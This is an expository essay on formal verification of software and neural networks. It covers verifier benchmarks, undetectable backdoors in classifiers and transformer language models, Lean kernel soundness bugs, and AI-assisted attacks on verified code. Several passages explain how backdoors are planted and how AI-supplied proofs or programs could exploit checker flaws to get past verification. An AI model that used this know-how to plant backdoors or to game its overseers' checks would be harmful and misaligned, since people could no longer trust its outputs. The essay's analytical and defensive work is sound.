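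These figures exclude programs whose long-run behaviour he couldn't establish, for instance because they neither stopped nor repeated a state. A program that opens the safe only after a very long run could be among them. Random strings of instructions are also unlike the programs that people or language models write. But the result does show that late violations rarely arise by chance, at least in short programs.

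Longer tests helped less with confidentiality. The test ran each program with each of the two secrets and compared what it had published after the same number of steps. At 64 steps, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, and raising the limit to 4,096 steps did not change this. All 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other wherever the test stopped.

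The results were the opposite for programs written to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle built a version of d for each of eight checkers, at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran d for the full limit was always right, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran d for half the limit and one that searched d's text for the forbidden instruction.

The danger therefore comes from programs written to get past the checker, which a capable AI system might write. But d defeats only a checker that has to answer yes or no. A checker that may decline to answer can refuse to approve d.

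### Programs that come in a checkable form

Omohundro's reply relies on this freedom to turn programs away. Pérez-Acle gives an exact condition for when it works, which is that the gatekeeper has a checkable list containing every program it must run and no program that breaks the rule. The list may include or omit any other safe program. Suppose the gatekeeper's only obligation is to run two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of these are safe, and it can recognise them from their text. If it must run every safe program, no such list exists. Designing for verification therefore works as long as programs on the list can meet the needs of the software's users.

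A crude rule for admitting machines can reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle measured this on all possible machines of a very simple kind, with three, four and five states, for which exact answers are available. A rule that admits a machine only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a rule that admits only machines that never publish anything admitted 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

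Linux's eBPF system lets people load small programs into the running kernel, for example to filter network traffic. A stray memory access there could crash the computer or expose its data, so a verifier examines each program first. It follows the possible paths through the code and tracks the range of values each variable can take. Suppose a program reads entry i of a table with entries numbered 0 to 15. If i comes from outside the program, it could be 200, so the verifier rejects the program. If the program first checks that i is between 0 and 15 and exits otherwise, the verifier accepts it.

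This way of checking also rejects safe programs. Suppose a program has checked that i is between 0 and 15, sets j to 15 − i, and then reads entry i + j, which is always entry 15. A checker that keeps only a separate range for each variable records that i and j are each between 0 and 15, so it must allow for any sum up to 30. It rejects the program, and the programmer has to rewrite it. The eBPF verifier also limits how many instructions it will examine, so it can reject a safe program because it has too many paths.

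Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, limits how long each program may run. Every operation uses up "gas", and the person who starts the program pays for a fixed amount. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes its changes. Every run therefore ends, even if nobody could have predicted whether the program would stop by itself, but users give up long computations. The limit also changes the rule from "answers eventually" to "answers before the gas runs out", which may be closer to what a customer wanted. The limit doesn't show that a program does no harm before it stops. By the budget theorem, a check that always correctly decides whether it does can take about as long as the run itself.

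A third approach is proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The program's author sends a formal proof that the program is safe, and the recipient only has to check the proof. For the program that reads entry i + j, the author could include a proof that i + j is always 15. The recipient's checker can confirm this quickly even if it could never have found the proof. Proof-carrying code accepts programs that a range check rejects, but it still rejects every safe program whose author has no proof, including the checker's own q.

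Proofs can also govern software that rewrites itself. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe program will still be safe after its next rewrite, because the new version might run some computation and then do something unsafe once it finishes. A system can instead keep its current version until it has a proof that the next one is safe. It can keep changing as long as it finds such proofs, but it has to give up improvements it can't prove safe and wait for the checking to finish.

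### AI systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of designing for verification to AI. They assume somebody has written a judge, a program that reads an AI system's input and output and approves or disapproves. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They therefore recommend building systems only from parts that are certain to finish running.

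A basic neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input. Any finite chain of such networks also stops. If every input has L bits, one could run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and submit each output to the judge. Melo and colleagues call the question decidable but intractable.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that makes the search unnecessary. The system runs the judge on each output and, if the judge rejects it, returns a fallback that the judge accepts. Every output the system returns is therefore one the judge accepts, whatever the network computed. For this to work, the network and the judge must both always finish, and every input must have an acceptable fallback. The filter takes extra computing time, and the fallback may be useless to the person who asked. Melo and colleagues think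 the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

The guarantee can fail when a system runs in a loop. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker, and nothing in the model ensures that it ever will, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of pieces. An agent puts the model inside another loop, where it repeatedly acts and reads the result, and this outer loop needs a limit too. If the agent never finishes, it may never produce a final output for the judge to examine. A judge that checks single outputs also doesn't check the combined effect of a long series of approved outputs.

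Melo and colleagues propose a counter for the entire run, or an internal parameter that forces the system into a final state after a limited number of steps. They want the limit to be closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, with only about 32 final states, so that specialists can examine each one. A machine that checked a billion states a second would need about 38 million years to check 2^80 states, while a supercomputer checking 10^18 a second would need two weeks.

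They also suggest giving the system a reward that shrinks over time until continuing is never worth it. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting, but it is weaker than a counter, which stops the system whatever it has learned. The shrinking reward works only if the system pursues that reward, and the proposal was meant to solve the problem that a trained system may not pursue the goal its developers wrote down.

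As Melo and colleagues stress, guaranteed halting doesn't make a system's behaviour good. They claim only that it makes other properties decidable, but that also requires a limit on the length of inputs. Pérez-Acle shows this with a variant of his program for the response rule. On request n, the variant runs some computation for n steps, then returns 1 if the computation has stopped and 0 if it hasn't. The variant finishes on every input, yet deciding whether it always returns 0 would mean deciding whether the computation ever stops.

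If input length is limited, as with the 2^L inputs, this obstacle disappears and the problem is again one of size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input for image classifiers, has about 1.2 million bits. Checking a classifier on every such image would take about 2^1,200,000 runs, so a proof about the classifier has to use the structure of the network.

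## How much of a neural network can be verified?

What we can verify about a basic neural network depends on how much computation a proof takes and whether anyone can write the desired property as a formula. Undecidability is not the obstacle, because such a network always halts and takes inputs of a fixed size.

### Robustness around one input

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Image classifiers can change their answer after changes to an image that are too small for people to notice. A classifier f gives each class j a score f_j(x) and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns the image x₀ to class c. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

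f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c and every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Here xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, all the brightness values may change at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps that a standard image file allows.

Robustness is used as a substitute specification because nobody has a formula for "this image shows a cat". It only requires that the network's answer stay the same near x₀, so a network that misclassifies x₀ can still satisfy it. It usually doesn't cover the same photograph rotated by a few degrees, because the rotated image lies far outside the permitted range, and a proof for one photograph doesn't carry over to another.

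### Loose bounds and splitting

A typical network applies the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) between its additions and multiplications. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A tiny network could have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units that each compute ReLU(x). If the output is the first unit minus the second, it is always 0.

A simple verifier tracks only the range of each unit. Each ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes that their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound but far too loose, because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

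Splitting on the sign of x fixes this. If x ≥ 0, both units equal x, so the output is x − x = 0. If x < 0, both units equal 0, so the output is again 0. In each case the units are linear functions of x, so the verifier can keep them as formulas and cancel them. If it tracked only ranges, it would still get −1 to 1 for x ≥ 0.

Good verifiers first try to tighten the bound without splitting. On this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 1/2, this is 1/2 for every x, and the lower bound is −1/2 by the same argument. Choosing a good slope halves the width of the output range with almost no extra computation, but only a split reduces that width to 0.

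Each unit whose input could have either sign may need a split, so n such units can give 2^n cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. A verifier could treat each pair of units in the tiny network separately, but the later layers of a real network combine the outputs of all the units. In practice, the inputs to many units keep the same sign over the entire permitted range, so those units need no split, and verifiers split the others only where the bound is still too loose.

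### Hard in the worst case

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that networks can encode logic puzzles in which the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". Nobody knows a method that solves every puzzle of this kind quickly.

A puzzle can be turned into a network that represents true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 when c is 1 and a and b are 0, which is the only case where the example clause fails, and equals 0 for every other assignment of 0s and 1s. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable needs a further check. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0. A verifier that could always quickly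 find such an input, or prove that none exists, would quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which most computer scientists believe no program can do.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes from a similar result that a safety check for a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. It could, but a worst-case theorem doesn't show that it will for any particular network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools solved every problem in a test of 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Random puzzles can be much easier than the worst ones, and so can the networks that people want to verify.

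### What the best verifiers handle

The same annual competition gives the best public measure of the field. Each task combines a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool scores by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, an input that violates it. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable slopes with splitting and runs on graphics processors, won in 2025. These are some of its results:

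| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice meets fixed rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Estimated distance matches the requested one | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Similar sentences get the same class | 433 | 647 | 0 |
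| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to the whole image | Local robustness | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days to check and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 verification problems for these networks within about two minutes each.

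The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table had no unresolved tasks, while the transformers, with fewer than a thousandth of its parameters, had 75 unresolved tasks out of 200. Difficulty depends more on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and what kinds of operations the network applies to them. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply computed values by each other, and these products are harder to bound than ReLU.

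The transformers in the competition are also simplified. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyse. However, the designers had removed the images that a basic method could already verify, so the 125 proofs are all on harder cases. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers.

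Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists six image classifiers trained this way and their certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a proof of local robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these images right, so training for verification lowers accuracy considerably.

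With a wider network, the verifier itself became the bottleneck. At ε = 2/255, this network classified more images correctly (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%). The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. If a unit's input z is always positive, the verifier doesn't need to split on whether the unit is on or off. One can replace z with ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t, which equals z for any t, but if t lies within the range of z, both new units can be on or off. The 2025 competition included networks that a tool had made harder to verify by adding ambiguous units in a similar way. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 tasks in that set. A developer could add such units to make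 it harder for outsiders to verify a network.

α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which its two developers produced in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. AI may therefore speed up the writing of verifiers, although faster programming doesn't remove the worst-case limit.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Local robustness is about inputs near one particular input. Understanding how a network works might allow a shorter proof of a claim about all inputs, as with the two counters that always stay equal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations lead to shorter proofs.

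Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, with about 8,300 parameters each, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The property to be verified was a lower bound on accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, inputs, so the network can be run on all of them. Doing so took about 2^47 arithmetic operations and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average.

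The researchers then worked out the network's algorithm. The network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest dominates. The network then copies the number it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can consider only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and make worst-case allowances for the rest. This reduced the computation to about 2^25 operations, about four million times fewer, and still proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

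Shorter proofs lost much more. At about 2^21 operations, the best proved only 70.2%. Gross and colleagues trace the losses to what they call structureless errors, the parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out and that look like noise. These small errors mostly have little effect in an actual run, but a proof that can't establish how they combine has to assume the worst combination. This allowance grows as the errors pass through more of the network, which is a bad sign for language models because they have dozens of layers, none of them fully explained.

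One advocate of formal methods for AI security regards the paper as close to a negative result, because even a toy task in a toy transformer needed proofs that would be impractical for a leading model. That seems right about certifying such models. But the experiment did support the narrower claim that better explanations give better proofs, and later work has used this. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which names two follow-up studies, treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should yield a tight bound from a short proof. Safety also depends on which property is proved. A network with a proven average accuracy of 95% can still fail on one input in twenty, and an attacker needs to find only one of those inputs.

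### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A common 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, so a machine that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 again. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and the software version, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines even when both work correctly.

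In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find images that a network misclassified when it ran, even though a verifier had proved it robust on those images. To account for their own rounding errors, some verifiers round their bounds outwards, so that the bounds always contain the exact real-number result.

Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in 2025 that this isn't enough, since the deployed network doesn't compute the exact result either. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. For instance, a unit that computes the sum above can act as a switch that is 1 in the verifier's calculation and 0 on the deployed machine. Every verifier they tested failed against such networks. To be safe, a verifier would have to cover every order of operations the machine might use, which they argue takes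 much more computation.

Rounding also causes problems in networks that were not built to deceive. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On one set of 200 image tasks, a tool called NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 claimed proofs. With the tolerance, 19 of these counted as wrong and NNV came last. Rounding may not be the main cause of these errors, because NNV can use a method on large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Even so, the 19 claims could be shown to be wrong only with the tolerance.

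For 2026 the organisers fixed one software version for checking counterexamples and stopped letting a borderline counterexample overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the verdicts reproducible, but that they still depend on the software. Anyone proving a property of a deployed network has to state what arithmetic the proof assumes, as Hoare proposed for ordinary programs. Even then, a faulty processor can produce results that differ from that arithmetic.

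### Backdoors that nobody can find

A backdoor in a neural network lets anyone who knows its secret get the output they want by slightly altering any input. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the person who trains a network can plant backdoors that nobody else can detect in a feasible amount of time.

Their first construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network checks whether certain fine details of the input form a valid signature, and gives the attacker's answer if they do. Otherwise it behaves normally. People who can only query the network will never find an input on which it misbehaves, because they would have to forge a signature. People who can read the weights might notice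 the signature check.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple training methods. One of these begins by drawing random weights, and the attacker draws them from a secretly skewed distribution. Telling the skewed weights from ordinary ones would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because a fast solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. If that belief is wrong, the backdoor may be detectable.

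This limits what a fast verifier can prove about robustness. The attacker can change the backdoored network's answer near every input, so the network isn't robust anywhere and a sound verifier cannot certify it. If a fast verifier certified honest networks of the same kind, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Any fast, sound verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks, even if they are robust. The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that takes exponential time, but that verifier has to work through the 2^n cases.

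In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformer language models, designed so that nobody without the trigger can set them off, even with full access to the weights. In the same year Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, suppose the right answer is a linear function of the input, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and the network is wrong on 1% of inputs. To get the answer for x, the user draws a random r, runs the network on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each of these two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%, even if x contains the attacker's trigger. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common result reduces the risk further.

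This defence depends on the structure of the right answers, and nobody has found such structure in photographs or conversations. Another defence is to control the training, but proving that the developer ran the stated training program isn't enough to stop the second construction, because the attacker follows the program and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. Someone other than the developer therefore has to supply the random numbers.

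### Which properties have a formula

The properties in the competition all relate a network's input numbers to its output numbers. One property requires that the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part change in a consistent direction when certain sensor readings shift. Another requires that a simulated drone flown by a neural controller return to a stable state from anywhere in a given region. A version of the specification format introduced in 2026 can also express properties that compare two networks or two runs of the same network.

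Properties of language are harder to state. The sentence classifiers in the table come closest to stating one. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers every point in a box around the numbers for one sentence and its known rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

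There is no accepted formula for honesty. If honesty means that every statement is true, the specification needs a formula for the truth of arbitrary English sentences. If it means that the model asserts only what it believes, the specification has to identify which pattern of numbers inside the network counts as a belief. Harm is just as hard to define. But a developer who can't define honesty can still specify that a system never sends a payment without a valid signature. Yao therefore goes too far in arguing that this difficulty makes safe machine learning a contradiction, on the grounds that developers use machine learning precisely where they can't list the rules.

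One way around the missing formula is to train a second network to score answers for honesty, then prove that the first network's answers always score above some threshold. That specification is precise, and a verifier might be able to prove it if the networks are small enough. But the proof would cover only the score, so the first network could meet the specification with false answers that the second network wrongly rates as honest.

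## Can the proof checker and the unverified code around it be trusted?

A formal proof about software helps its users only if several other things also work. Engineers use the term trusted base for everything that must work correctly for a proof to hold in practice and that the proof itself does not cover. For a program with a correctness proof in Lean, the trusted base includes these layers:

| Layer | Its job | What a fault there can do |
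|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Rejects invalid proofs | Let a false theorem pass |
| Axioms | Supply the statements that a proof takes for granted | Let a false theorem pass |
| Compiler | Turns the source code into machine code | Produce a program that differs from the one in the proof |
| Runtime | Reserves memory and reads files while the program runs | Crash the program or corrupt its memory |
| Operating system | Manages the disk, the network and other programs | Lose or alter data |
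| Unproved code | Does whatever the proofs leave out | Anything an ordinary bug can do |

The specification and the processor are also part of the trusted base, but they raise separate problems. If the kernel or the axioms are faulty, the theorem itself may be false. Faults in the other layers normally affect only the running program.

### Why the kernel is small

Lean's automatic proof tools are large and change often, so they have bugs, but the kernel still checks every proof they produce. For example, the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) describe a bug in which a tool called grind could treat two ways of writing the same binary number as different numbers. In one case grind built a proof on this error, and the kernel rejected the proof.

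A kernel can be small enough for one person to read in full or rewrite from scratch, and several people have done so. Lean lists its reference kernel in C++, two independent kernels in Rust (nanoda and nanobruijn) and one in Lean itself (lean4lean), and it has a public site where anyone can submit another. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one is wrong, and their developers can use that proof to look for the error. Checking proofs with a second kernel can also be quick. According to Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page, a newer kernel called kiota took 37 minutes to check Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. It gave no wrong verdicts on the site's valid and invalid test proofs, though it declined a few.

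Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, one of which makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Users can add more, and one false axiom may be enough to prove anything, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. In a discussion of proofs written by amateurs and AI systems, Rute (2025) estimated that each additional axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

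### Who checks the checker?

People can try to prove the kernel correct too, but some program has to check that proof. If that program is Lean's own kernel, a bug that makes it accept false theorems could also make it accept the false theorem that it has no bugs. If it is the kernel of another proof assistant, people have to trust that kernel instead. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if Lean's rules are free of contradiction, Lean can't prove that they are, so a proof in Lean can show at most that a kernel applies the rules correctly.

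Compilers have a similar problem. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. It also copies this behavior into each new version of itself that it compiles, so someone who read the source code of both programs would see nothing wrong.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) lists this "infinite regress of trust" among nine obstacles to reliable claims about software security. The regress has to stop at something unproven, which people trust because they have read it, tested it, or compared it with versions other people wrote. This evidence can be very good, but it is the same kind people have for unverified software, and it can be wrong.

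### Two kernel bugs in one week

A soundness bug lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of the oldest still in use. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within six days.

Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. The kernel has to reject expressions that contain a variable nothing has introduced. It did this for definitions and theorems, but not for a third kind of declaration, whose contents Lean hides from the rest of a proof. A metaprogram, which builds proofs while Lean processes a file, could exploit the gap, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers point out that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

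The kernel assumes that other parts of Lean built its data in the normal way, but a hostile metaprogram can place malformed data directly in the memory they share. Henrik Böving, who works on a checking tool called comparator, explained this in a thread that Hanson (2026) opened, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Everyday Lean is fast because it assumes a well-meaning user, and Böving thinks it would be very hard to make it safe against a hostile one. Comparator instead treats every submitted file as malicious. It has the proof written out as text and rebuilt from that text before a kernel checks it, so malformed data in memory does not survive. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator.

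Because of the second bug, Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it.

Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, had a bug that let someone prove a contradiction by using an invalid expression, according to the developers' postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Data types in Lean can have parameters. For example, "numbers" is the parameter in "list of numbers". To handle certain types that contain other types, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. If none of the type's data used a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel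 never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. The part of Lean that reads ordinary files would have caught an invalid expression, so an exploit needs a metaprogram that sends the declaration straight to the kernel.

Writing this proof out as text did not help, because the error was in the content of the proof and comparator passed it to the same faulty kernel. The independent kernel nanoda did check the parameter, but a week-old copy wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, and so accepted the disproof too. This was due to an unrelated bug in how nanoda handled expressions that extract one field from a record. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug and a fix was available, so a current copy would have caught the false proof. Checking with lean4lean would not have helped, because its developers had copied the bug when they ported that part of the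 official kernel.

If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one bad proof in a million. Some evidence suggests that independently written programs do fail independently. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran random programs through many compilers and never saw two unrelated ones produce the same wrong output. But this arithmetic assumes that nobody chose the input to defeat both checkers, and the Collatz proof used a flaw in each. Kumar believes this was a coincidence of timing, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

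Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, then looked for others. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, from 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the two July fixes. Five of the twelve fix definite soundness bugs. Two of those bugs, including the Collatz bug, also affected people who used comparator without an external checker such as nanoda.

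These bugs give little reason to doubt the mathematics proved in Lean, since an honest user writing ordinary Lean would not have triggered either of the July bugs. They matter more where an AI system supplies the proof and the recipient relies on the checker, as with proof-carrying code. An AI system that benefits when its proofs are accepted benefits as much from exploiting a kernel bug as from finding a valid proof. Rute wrote in December 2025 that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks, but the Collatz disproof appeared seven months later.

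### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's Lean version of Andrew Wiles's famously long proof has 13 million lines, too many for anyone to check by reading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault this time was outside the kernel.

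Lean's function for extracting part of a string has two forms, a logical definition that the kernel uses to check proofs and compiled code that runs fast. Trail of Bits, using GPT-5.6 to review code, found that the two gave different results on a request for one byte at an extremely large position. The logical definition returned the empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string.

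Normally this bug would affect only programs that use the function, not proofs. But Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts its answer as a step in a proof. Trail of Bits proved by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty and by `native_decide` that it was not. Any theorem follows from such a contradiction. For example, the first proof implies that "the piece is empty or Fermat's Last Theorem is true" is true. The second proof rules out the first half of that statement, so the second half must be true.

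An independent kernel would not have found the faulty function, because it doesn't rerun the compiled code. It only receives an axiom stating what that code returned. The list of axioms did expose the problem, because it included one from `native_decide` as well as the three standard ones. Anyone who accepts only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof. People who allow `native_decide`, for instance when a calculation would take the kernel too long, must also trust the compiler and the compiled library, because a bug in either can make a false theorem pass the check.

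### A verified program with two bugs

A program can also have a security hole even when the theorem proved about it is true. Lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that if lean-zip compresses any data smaller than one gigabyte (1,073,741,824 bytes), at any compression level, and then decompresses the result, the original data comes back. The theorem does not cover compressed files from elsewhere, which are what an attacker would send.

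In April 2026 a blogger had Anthropic's model Claude attack lean-zip, and described the results in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first deleted all theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that test code on huge numbers of altered inputs to find failures, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 malicious files based on known weaknesses of zlib. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in 105,823,818 runs, but the campaign uncovered two bugs.

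One was a heap buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, a bug that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. Attackers can sometimes use such a bug to take control of the program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Numbers on a 64-bit machine start again at 0 after 2^64 − 1, like those on Hoare's toy machine after 3. If the data size recorded in a file was 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum was 2^64 + 23, which the machine stored as 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed up to 2^64 − 1 bytes to be read into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, and every version of Lean 4 had it. Lean 4.29.1 fixed it on 14 April and added checks to similar calculations, so that an overflow there would crash the program instead of corrupting memory.

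The other bug let an attacker crash lean-zip. Its parser for ZIP archives, which no theorems covered, read the size of the data from the file's header and requested that much memory without comparing it with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first.

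Both attacks used the same unchecked number. If someone had proved that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains, neither attack would have worked on lean-zip, but the runtime bug would still have left other Lean programs vulnerable.

Several readers objected that the post's title overstates the finding. "Lean proved this program was correct" followed by "I found a bug" suggests that Lean accepted a wrong proof, when the kernel made no mistake and the theorem was correct. The reply was that people run the whole program, and someone who loses money through a buffer overflow won't care that the fault was in the runtime. The objection is right about the title, and the post places both bugs outside what the proofs cover. But that boundary is easy to lose track of. The post describes the code that Claude attacked as "purely the verified code", although it included the unverified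 parser.

The clean record of the application code is also weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. The fuzzers watched for crashes and memory errors, which Lean's type system largely prevents even in programs without a correctness theorem. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, credited the type system. The main theorem guarantees that decompression returns the right data, which the experiment tested much less directly.

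Cryptographers had a similar argument in February 2026. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from CE Labs. CE Labs answered that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Both sides could be right if the bugs were in unverified parts of libraries that customers thought were entirely verified.

### Where bugs gather

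Older studies compared verified and unverified code more systematically. Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found six cases of wrong code in its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. In one, CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, so it evaluated −1 as greater than a value that was either 0 or 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert produced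 an instruction containing −44,432, but the 16-bit field can't hold a number below −32,768. The assembler, a separate program, caught the error.

Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the program, although it was designed mainly to find bugs there and had found them in all the other compilers. After CompCert's developers extended the proof to some of the faulty front-end code, Csmith found no more wrong-code bugs in the development version in six years of processor time.

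Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of testing and code review.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |
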